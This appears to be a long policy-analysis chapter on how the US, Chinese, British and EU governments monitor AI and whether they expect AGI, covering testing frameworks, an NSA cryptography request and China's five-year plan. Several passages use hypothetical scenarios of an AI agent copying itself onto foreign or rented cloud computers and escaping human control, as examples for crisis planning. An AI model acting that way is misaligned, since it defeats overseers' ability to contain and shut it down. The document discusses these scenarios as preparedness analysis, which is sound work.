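The AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. By July 2025 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The last change followed Trump's campaign to call AI "super intelligence", so the new name is not evidence of what the staff test for.

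Under Biden's memorandum, the centre was the government's main contact for AI developers. Its tests were voluntary, or "subject to private sector cooperation", and the memorandum set no penalty for a company that refused. Before a model's release, the centre's staff would test it for dangerous abilities and give the company the results and any suggested fixes. Other agencies handled the classified tests and had to share their results with the centre within 30 days. The Action Plan kept the centre and also directed it to publish guidelines that help agencies test AI for their own purposes, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

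These tests are a form of monitoring that could have produced useful public evidence about AGI. Biden had asked the institute for ways to measure how well models do in science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Publishing the results every few months would have let outsiders see how the government judged progress.

Such a series is unlikely at present. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). The version PBS News published adds that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The White House promotes the AI industry, so staff who answer to it may find it harder to report unwelcome results. The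 public can't check, because the centre no longer publishes its results.

This evidence could fit either a small, neglected office or a secret effort to track progress toward AGI. The vacancy at the top fits neglect better, because an administration that expected AGI within two years and wanted to follow its progress would have good reason to fill the post, unless it had moved the serious testing to the NSA.

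### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX that allow it to use more of their AI technology in classified settings. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model allowed on the Pentagon's classified network until a dispute that spring over limits on its military use. In early March the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had historically kept for foreign firms. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in May that relying on a single partner was "irresponsible".

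The department was already using these models widely. More than 1.3 million of its personnel had tried GenAI.mil, an internal platform that opened in December 2025. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had used it to write operations orders in about six weeks, a job that normally takes nine to 12 months. In the war with Iran, the armed forces combined Claude with Maven, a system built by Palantir, to sift intelligence and suggest hundreds of targets.

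Buying current AI makes sense whether or not an agency expects AGI, so the purchases are not evidence of that expectation (in the terms set out earlier, the likelihood ratio is close to one). A general who can have a plan in six weeks instead of nine months will want the software even if AI never improves again. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, since the department had just quarrelled with its only supplier. That quarrel probably also prompted a clause in Trump's June memorandum directing agencies to make sure no company can switch off or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

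Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes the best case for treating adoption as a form of preparation. She argues that a government that does not use AI will be too slow and too ignorant to handle the problems advanced AI brings, and that agencies that delay may later adopt it in a rush, during a crisis, with too little testing. If she is right, a government that expected AGI should be using AI now. But her argument applies most strongly to the agencies that would have to oversee the technology and its effects, and she found the civilian side of government especially slow to adopt it. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, which suggests that the US government has bought AI mostly for military advantage.

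### The testing framework that the White House did not publish

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a way for the government to see powerful models before release. The White House gave agencies 60 days to set it up, and it has several steps:

1. Officials develop a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", in other words for how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.
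2. They set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
3. A company may ask whether a model that it is developing qualifies.
4. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
5. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical systems can repair weaknesses early.

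The order prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models, so on paper the monitoring depends on developers' consent.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Four days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy, and that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for answers. The 132 pages that the government gave to Protect Democracy have revealed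 only part of the framework.

The White House had a good reason to keep some of this secret. If it published the hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and criminals would learn what the government worries about most. That reason does not cover the framework's general terms, such as what companies promise and what happens when a model fails. Congress and the public had to judge a policy in force without knowing those terms.

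The secrecy has also been incomplete. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the June order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published 11 days before Trump signed it. By August, reporters knew that the framework existed and roughly what it was for.

None of this shows that officials expect AGI. The threshold depends on hacking, so a model that could break into banks would be covered even if it could not write a decent business plan. An agency watching for AGI would need a much broader test, because this one might not cover a model that matched human experts at everything except hacking.

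The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. The June order gives the administration no authority to reject models, so if VandeHei is right that it has rejected or withdrawn several, officials must be relying on other laws or on informal pressure. They have plenty of informal leverage, since companies that want federal contracts know what happened to Anthropic in March. Either approach is a form of control over developers, and the public can't see how often or why the government uses it.

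### The cryptography request

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are too hard in practice to solve without the key. In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics that they might solve some of these problems. According to VandeHei, the administration and the AI companies first discussed this privately that summer. The companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, told officials that they had not broken encryption but might plausibly do so with enough computing power.

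In the first week of December, the NSA issued a public warning and then guidance on switching to stronger encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. The Times cited people familiar with the matter and said the request was made in the preceding weeks. This timing fits VandeHei's account if the companies raised the problem in the summer and the request followed in the autumn. The Financial Times reported separately that unpublished discoveries had prompted the NSA's warning, not the cryptography papers Anthropic had just released.

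According to VandeHei, one motive was some intelligence officials' fear that China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption first. He could not establish whether every company had agreed to pause.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and they saw no immediate threat. They announced no pause in the statement, but wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The White House promoted the statement on social media, along with one in which Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and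 the government.

Three days later the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could be right that it isn't slowing AI even if it asked for a pause in one narrow field. Still, the evidence for that request comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has produced a document. Clayton's praise makes it hard to doubt that the government and the companies had been talking. The NSA likely asked them to stop, but this is contested.

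The case is the best available evidence that the US government can deal secretly with frontier developers on a matter of national importance. The government kept the talks quiet for perhaps five or six months, with several companies and at least two agencies involved. Several news organisations then revealed them within days, around the time the NSA needed the public to act. A secret with more participants and no planned end would probably be harder to keep.

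The episode is much weaker evidence about AGI, because the NSA would guard against a threat to encryption from any source. But it did give officials a first-hand look at models improving faster than their makers had expected. Some officials may have privately moved up their estimates of when AGI will arrive, though none of the reports says so.

### A warning system with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has openly dismissed talk of AI catastrophe, yet in October 2026 he was preparing for some of the same dangers. In an Axios interview published on 3 October, he complained of "alarmism without solutions" from AI leaders, who had called in September for slower work on the most advanced models. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he said they should slow down themselves. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) describes both these remarks and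 a plan, also reported by Axios, under which the United States would propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

The purpose is to let both governments act before a problem spreads. If an agent built in California began copying itself onto computers in Shanghai, for example, Chinese officials who had not been warned might take it for an American attack. In New York in September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed AI agents that escape human control, and terrorists or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

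This is planning for effects, and by October it was public but still a proposal. Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. The proposal is compatible with that remark, because a duty to report accidents would not limit what either country builds, but the remark leaves little room for anything more ambitious.

The proposal shows that senior officials now treat loss of control over AI as a practical subject for diplomacy, but not that they expect AGI. An agent can escape and do damage without matching human experts at most kinds of work, much as a computer virus can. Worry about today's agents would be enough reason for a government to want a warning system.

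### Improvising or adapting

Critics of the administration say it is making up its AI policy as it goes along. The lawmakers whom Tucker reported on called it ad hoc. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order for the legal site Lawfare "AI Governance by Phone Call". Events that autumn gave such critics more to cite. At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which, as the Associated Press put it, companies would in effect police themselves. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, stood beside him and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the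 director of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). An administration with a settled plan would probably not have needed a new coordinating body four months after signing two major documents on AI.

Defenders can reply that nobody could have written a settled plan. Biden's staff conceded in 2024 that precise prediction was impossible, and by 2026 models were improving faster than the companies expected. So a government has to respond to each development as it comes, and a detailed law might be out of date before it took effect. VandeHei thought the NSA's handling of the encryption problem looked like "smart, proactive thinking". Officials heard about a danger before it did any harm, tried to contain it, and pushed companies towards stronger encryption.

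The reply is convincing about the encryption case but less so about the institutions. Speed does not explain why the testing centre had no permanent leader in November, or why the White House finalised a framework in August and then kept its terms from Congress. The new arrangements also did not fit their first serious test. The June framework applies when a company prepares to release a model, but the encryption problem arose from research inside the companies, months before anything reached the public. The NSA learned of it because the companies chose to tell it, which the framework did not require them to do.

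## What China, Britain, the European Union and others have prepared

China matters more to the claim than any other foreign government, because a Chinese state programme to build AGI would be the strongest argument for an American one. The Chinese government publishes its main AI plans. In March 2026 the national legislature approved a five-year plan that includes a promise to explore paths to "general AI", but specialists disagree about whether this means AGI. Britain and the European Union have prepared mostly by testing models and regulating the companies that build them.

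### What the Chinese plans contain

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* lists its main goals as matching competitors by 2020, leading the world in some fields of AI by 2025, and becoming the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about €130 billion) by 2030, with related industries worth ten times as much. A country could lead the world in AI in 2030 without anyone having built AGI, so the 2030 goal is not a date for AGI.

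Since then the emphasis has moved from research to use. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and in August 2025 the State Council issued a detailed policy with adoption milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The initiative aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

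Translators render the disputed term, 通用人工智能, as "general AI", "general artificial intelligence" or "AGI". It appears in documents with quite different purposes. Most of the wording in the table comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The 2026 wording comes from a LessWrong thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

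| Date | Where it appears | Chinese wording | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | State Council's AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | A research topic in mathematics and theory |
| 2020 | Name of a state-backed institute in Beijing | 北京通用人工智能研究院 | Research on agents with core human mental abilities |
| May 2023 | Measures by the city of Beijing | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Research on robots and brain-inspired systems |
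| June 2025 | Meeting at the industry ministry | 通用大模型 ("general large models") | Models for use in many industries |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | One item in a list of AI technologies |

Commentators disagree about how new the 2026 clause is. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's reading of all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, calls the AGI mention the first since a brief one in 2023 at a session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Yet the same six-character Chinese term was already in the 2017 plan. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the term from that plan but later writes, inconsistently, that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it by name. By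 2026 the term had gone from being part of a research topic's title to naming something the state wants to develop.

A five-year plan also has more force than most Chinese policy papers. It shapes budgets and regulation, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on its priorities, so even half a sentence could affect spending. The original poster thought that giving AGI only half a sentence in 140 pages meant the planners probably didn't understand what it would mean, but a simpler explanation is that they had something more modest in mind.

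The text around the clause supports the modest explanation. Euclera's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan* mentions general AI at the end of a sentence about AI that handles images and sound as well as text, AI agents, robots and "swarm intelligence". In a second passage, which commentators have mostly ignored, the planners promise to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" as part of research on the brain. Neither passage has a deadline, a budget or a lead agency. Elsewhere in the plan they are more precise, promising 500,000 new base stations for faster mobile networks.

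MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields, which sounds more like a crash programme. In Euclera's translation, what appears to be the same pledge applies to weak points in China's supply chains, and its examples start with chips and machine tools and do not include AI models. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

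China's economic forecasts also suggest that its planners do not expect AGI before 2030. In March 2026 the head of the country's main planning agency projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The 2017 plan had already set a 2030 target of 10 trillion yuan for industries related to AI. The two figures may not cover quite the same industries, but the number would probably have risen a great deal if planners had come to expect AGI by then.

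### Two meanings of one Chinese phrase

English has separate terms for general-purpose AI and AGI, but Chinese uses 通用人工智能 for both. 通用 means "general" or "in common use", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Luong notes in *Two Loops* (2026) that Chinese documents use the phrase for broadly capable AI without equating it with human intelligence, although such a system might match people in some or all areas.

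Chinese officials certainly use 通用 in the weaker sense. At the June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry contrasted general models with ones made for a single industry, and the five-year plan draws the same contrast in the sentence after the disputed clause. Two contests in December 2023 provide even clearer evidence. Companies in Inner Mongolia and project teams in Anhui competed to find applications for 通用人工智能, with subsidies for some of the winners in Anhui. Since they could only apply technology that already existed, the organisers must have meant the AI of 2023.

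Other uses fit AGI better. The Beijing institute was founded in 2020, with support from the city and two national ministries, to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. In *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua translated the disputed clause into English as a plan to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". That is good evidence that the government isn't embarrassed by the AGI reading, but weaker evidence of what the drafters meant, since a translator may have chosen the most familiar English term.

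Euclera's version also has China exploring pathways "towards" general AI, which implies that China doesn't have it yet. The Chinese text has no word for "towards". It refers to the development paths of general AI, which could equally mean ways to improve products already on sale. "General AI" here most likely means AI that is more capable and flexible than today's, with no fixed level in mind. The clause is still a sign of official interest, but it doesn't give an official timeline and isn't evidence of a belief that AGI is near.

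### China's preparations for accidents and job losses

China's plans for dealing with the effects of AI are easier to interpret than its plans for building it. The five-year plan calls for managing AI's risks from development to use, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to AI Safety in China, this closely follows remarks President Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in April 2025. The only dangers the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, none of which requires AGI. The plan also mentions employment several times, and tells officials to track AI's effect on jobs and help people retrain.

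Some people at the legislative meetings that approved the plan wanted it to go further. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed a system for handling AI emergencies, with several ministries involved and regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, who runs a cybersecurity company, warned that AI could escape human control as it gained "superhuman" abilities. Both belong to an advisory body, so they were advising the government, not stating its policy.

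China's control over developers goes much further than the voluntary American arrangements. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes rules under which a company must pass a government security review before it offers a chatbot to the public. The company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that its model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The purpose of the rules is censorship, but the government could also use these powers to stop a dangerous model. In that limited sense, China is better prepared than the United States, whatever its leaders think about AGI.

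### The call for an American "Manhattan Project"

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. On 19 November 2024, the commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. It made 32 recommendations and listed this one first among the ten most important. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024).

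The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that determines which government orders suppliers must fill first. A chipmaker that could not fill every order would then have to supply the AGI project before its commercial customers.

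In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said he thought the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He noted that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also used contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

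This would have been a national AGI project, the strongest of the four kinds of preparation. But the Commission only advises Congress and can't start or fund a programme, so headlines that treat its recommendation as a government plan are wrong. In June 2026 Representative Harrigan was still proposing that the Pentagon study whether to have a national AGI project.

The Commission's definition of AGI would also have made the project hard to run. It described systems "as good as or better than" people in all areas of thought that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that a system can't be required both to equal people and to beat the best of them. If a contractor built a system that only equaled people, it could reasonably say it had finished, and the government could reasonably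 refuse to pay.

### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for support for this claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

The chapter on technology does contain much evidence that China wants to lead in AI. It covers more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, the 2017 plan that came after a Google program beat China's top Go player, and a target to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. It cites as a precedent Project 596, the national programme that gave China the atomic bomb in 1964.

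Nearly all of this would look the same if China had no interest in AGI. A country cut off from foreign chips by American export controls will pay to develop its own, whatever it wants them for. The chapter also includes evidence against a close race. Engineers and others in the industry told the New York Times in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind on generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. That gap made the urgency harder to justify, though it doesn't show that China wasn't trying.

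The case might have relied on secret evidence, but Kuiken's account makes this less likely. USCC received classified briefings from intelligence agencies, and it told Congress in a letter that it had put what it learned either in the public report or, where appropriate, in a classified annex. Any classified annex could contain the evidence Lovely couldn't find. But Kuiken said he had told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. He would have had less need to argue from possible surprise if he had seen a secret report of a Chinese AGI project.

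Kuiken's argument is still a serious one. If being second to AGI would be a disaster, a government might sensibly act on a small chance that its rival is ahead, much as it might stockpile vaccines for a disease that hasn't appeared. This is a reason to hurry in case China is racing, but Helberg stated as fact that it was. An American race started as a precaution would also give China the same reason to start one. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

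Lovely's article also has weaknesses. He listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3", which cast doubt on the Commission's expertise but have no bearing on China's aims. He also argued that the 2017 plan's revenue targets looked like ordinary industrial growth. They did, but a seven-year-old plan was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Still, Lovely claimed only that the report hadn't proved its point, and he was right.

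### What the Commission has published since

By February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Axios asked the commissioners whether it had made them more anxious. Kuiken took it as a reason for decisive action. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, said complacency worried him more than a lack of regulation. R1 showed that Chinese companies were closer to American ones than many people had thought, but a good model from a private company isn't evidence of a state project.

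The 2025 annual report emphasized quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes a call for a broad initiative to keep the United States ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. The Commission argued that whichever country led in these fields would control the encryption that the digital economy depends on.

In March 2026 the Commission published *Two Loops*, a paper by its own analyst Ngor Luong that is hard to reconcile with Helberg's claim. *Two Loops* describes American companies as betting that enormous computing power will produce transformative AI, while China relies on getting AI into use everywhere and improving it as it spreads. The paper is staff research, so the commissioners haven't necessarily changed their minds, but it weakens the case for citing the Commission as an authority on a Chinese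 race to AGI.

### A race to AGI or AI for every factory

The Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. Its article traces the effort from the 2017 plan through the Beijing institute and the city's 2023 measures to a software centre for AGI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2024 and a Shanghai programme in April 2025. The same month, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The foundation argues that the party wants both AGI and wide application, because useful products pay for research and keep the public content, while research frees the country from reliance on foreign technology.

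The local programmes are real and are the strongest evidence in this case. The institute is a publicly announced, state-backed effort to build something much like AGI, which makes it an example of the fourth kind of preparation. The article gives no budget for it, though, and many governments pay for ambitious laboratories without expecting quick success. Some of the other evidence is weaker than the article suggests. None of the passages it quotes from Xi's speeches or the AI Plus policy contains the term 通用人工智能. The article says AI Plus promotes "applied AGI", but the policy itself discusses AI agents, smart devices and models for science. The article also treats a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, as a sign of what the state believes, but American executives say much the same and few people would read that as US policy.

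Luong, by contrast, explains why applying AI widely could be a strategy in its own right, not just a slower route to AGI. Most Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models. They also charge little. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on a combined index of tests. Low prices bring in users, who find faults and build improvements. In a second cycle, factory robots and machines produce data that companies can use to train better models. Luong argues that export limits on advanced chips do little to stop this second cycle because China already has the factories.

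Other readers of the five-year plan agree about its emphasis. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced research. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to "bet big" on robots and humanoids, among other systems. Open publication by Chinese companies is also evidence against a race to AGI, because a state that expected the first AGI to give it a decisive lead would have a strong reason to stop its companies from giving away their best work. That reason would be weaker while those companies were still behind.

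Spending appears to support the same side. In 2025 four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI equipment, against less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers, although another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. The largest American training run that Luong lists used about 33 times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one. But export controls keep the best chips out of China, so China might have spent a similar amount that year whether its government was desperate for AGI or content with factory robots. Luong leaves open whether China chose its approach or was forced into it.

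China's chip policy offers a somewhat better test. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware. Domestic chips are generally slower and harder to program, so a government that cared only about reaching AGI first would let its companies use whatever chips they could get. Accepting the delay makes more sense if the goal is a secure industry for the next 20 years. The policy could still be part of a longer race if leaders expect the United States to cut off the remaining supply of foreign chips.

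Taken together, the public record makes it likely that China funds some research aimed at AGI and puts far more effort into spreading the AI it already has. It contains no sign of a single, centrally run AGI project. This silence counts for less than it would in the United States, where journalists, lawsuits and members of Congress can force documents into the open. China has few equivalents, so a small secret project could easily escape notice there. (How well a large one could hide is a separate question, taken up later.)

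### Britain's institute and its risk register

Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the science ministry, and its staff test advanced models, some before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. The institute started without legal power to make companies hand over a model. Like the American testing centre, it does monitoring work.

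Britain's main tool for crisis planning, the National Security Risk Assessment, nearly rules out AGI by design. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines this assessment, which underlies the country's public register of risks. Officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact, but they leave out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that they judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. AI is listed as a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

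The two-year limit matters more here than the likelihood floor. In some forecasts, the chance of a disaster from advanced AI is far above one in 100,000 a year, so an official who accepted them could argue that the risk meets the floor. But an official who was sure in 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2030 still couldn't enter it as an emerging risk, because 2030 is more than two years away. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what British officials believe from AGI's absence from the register.

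Mengesha and colleagues can point to pandemic influenza as a precedent. It topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for it. But people without symptoms spread Covid-19, which the influenza plans had not allowed for. The government had anticipated roughly the right kind of disaster but was still unready because its plans fitted one version too closely. AI may be even harder to prepare for, since experts disagree widely about when dangerous systems will arrive and which dangers will come first.

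They would rather start from what the government must be able to do. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to order the computers switched off. If no one has that power, the government can close that gap now.

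The method has three steps:

1. Collect scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, vary three features, such as whether someone intended the harm. Three features with two options each give eight combinations, so planners can't fill the list with versions of their favourite threat.
2. Rate each government capability against each scenario. Raters ask whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it, and then score how well it would work and what harm it might do.
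3. Choose which capabilities to build first, using a stated rule. A cautious government might pick those that help in most scenarios and never backfire, while one worried mainly about extinction might pick those that only the worst cases need.

In a trial, some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, so a single gap could have ruined the response. Existing institutions coped better with biological and cyber scenarios, presumably because Britain already has agencies for disease and hacking. Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. If that held up, a government could begin this work before ministers agreed on how dangerous AI is. But the team rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities it had listed, at most twice each, and says it doesn't hold strongly to the results.

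Britain already has part of what such a system would need. A separate National Capabilities Assessment tests how well the government could respond to many kinds of emergency. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and reviewers looked for weaknesses in it for the first time. The Government Office for Science has also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which are meant for planning and are not forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the scenarios don't lead to a list of actions. Britain also has a testing institute, but no published plan connects its work with the assessment and the scenarios.

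### The European Union and other governments

The European Union relies mainly on law. Its AI Act of 2024 has no category for AGI but regulates "general-purpose" AI models. That term has the weaker of the two meanings that are confused in Chinese. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are backed by fines.

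The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. By the figures in Luong's paper, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max passed that mark in 2025 with 1.5 times as many, and xAI's Grok 4 used 50 times as many. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves and problems in keeping AI under human control among the possible systemic risks, so its drafters had considered some of the dangers that people associate with AGI. They set no date for them. (The date that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has given for human-like reasoning belongs with other officials' forecasts.)

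Canada, Japan and South Korea each set up an AI safety institute in 2024. Such institutes are the most common form of preparation outside the great powers, and are cheap compared with building frontier models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, governments have also linked these institutes, asked or required companies to publish safety frameworks, ordered them to report serious incidents, and updated their own emergency plans. Most of this work depends on identifying specific dangers in advance. For instance, a company's test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons won't help a government decide what to do if a model escapes.

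## Dates that officials have given for AGI

None of the laws and national plans described so far gives a date for AGI, but some speeches and scenarios do. The best-known date from a serving leader came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In May 2025 she said the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. When a campaign group asked for her evidence, the Commission cited statements by the heads of three American technology companies. Britain has published scenarios in which AI reaches human level by 2030, without estimating how likely they are. The Pentagon's head of research dismissed warnings about such systems in September 2026 and gave no date.

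### A forecast in a budget speech

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), von der Leyen argued that the EU's long-term budget was too rigid and used AI as an example of how fast the world can change. When negotiators designed the budget in 2019 and 2020, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She spent one more sentence on how hard innovation is to predict before turning to storms, floods and heatwaves.

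Her argument would have worked with almost any date. The expected date had moved by 24 years in about five years, which is a good reason to keep some money uncommitted even if the new forecast is also wrong. So whoever wrote the speech had little reason to check the year carefully.

The claim is also weaker than a forecast of AGI, because reasoning is only one of the abilities AGI would need and a system can approach human reasoning without matching it. News coverage overstated the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) says von der Leyen claimed that AI would "reach human-level reasoning". Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, describes her sentence as a statement about superintelligence, a word she didn't use in the speech.

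### Where the forecast came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out what the forecast was based on. According to Combs, the Commission eventually supplied its sources, which were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter to von der Leyen. MLex counted 73 scientists among the signatories, from Europe, Britain and North America. A week later the number had passed 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), a commentary by two of the people behind the letter. The letter asked her to retract the statement, examine companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.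 In the passages quoted by the blogger peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the signatories described the executives' remarks as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology" and warned that repeating them unchecked would damage Europe's reputation as a trusted source of scientific knowledge.

The scientists were right that the evidence was weak. All three executives' companies sell AI or the chips that run it, and they gain when governments believe great advances are close. The Commission cited no study, expert panel or test of its own to support the executives' claims.

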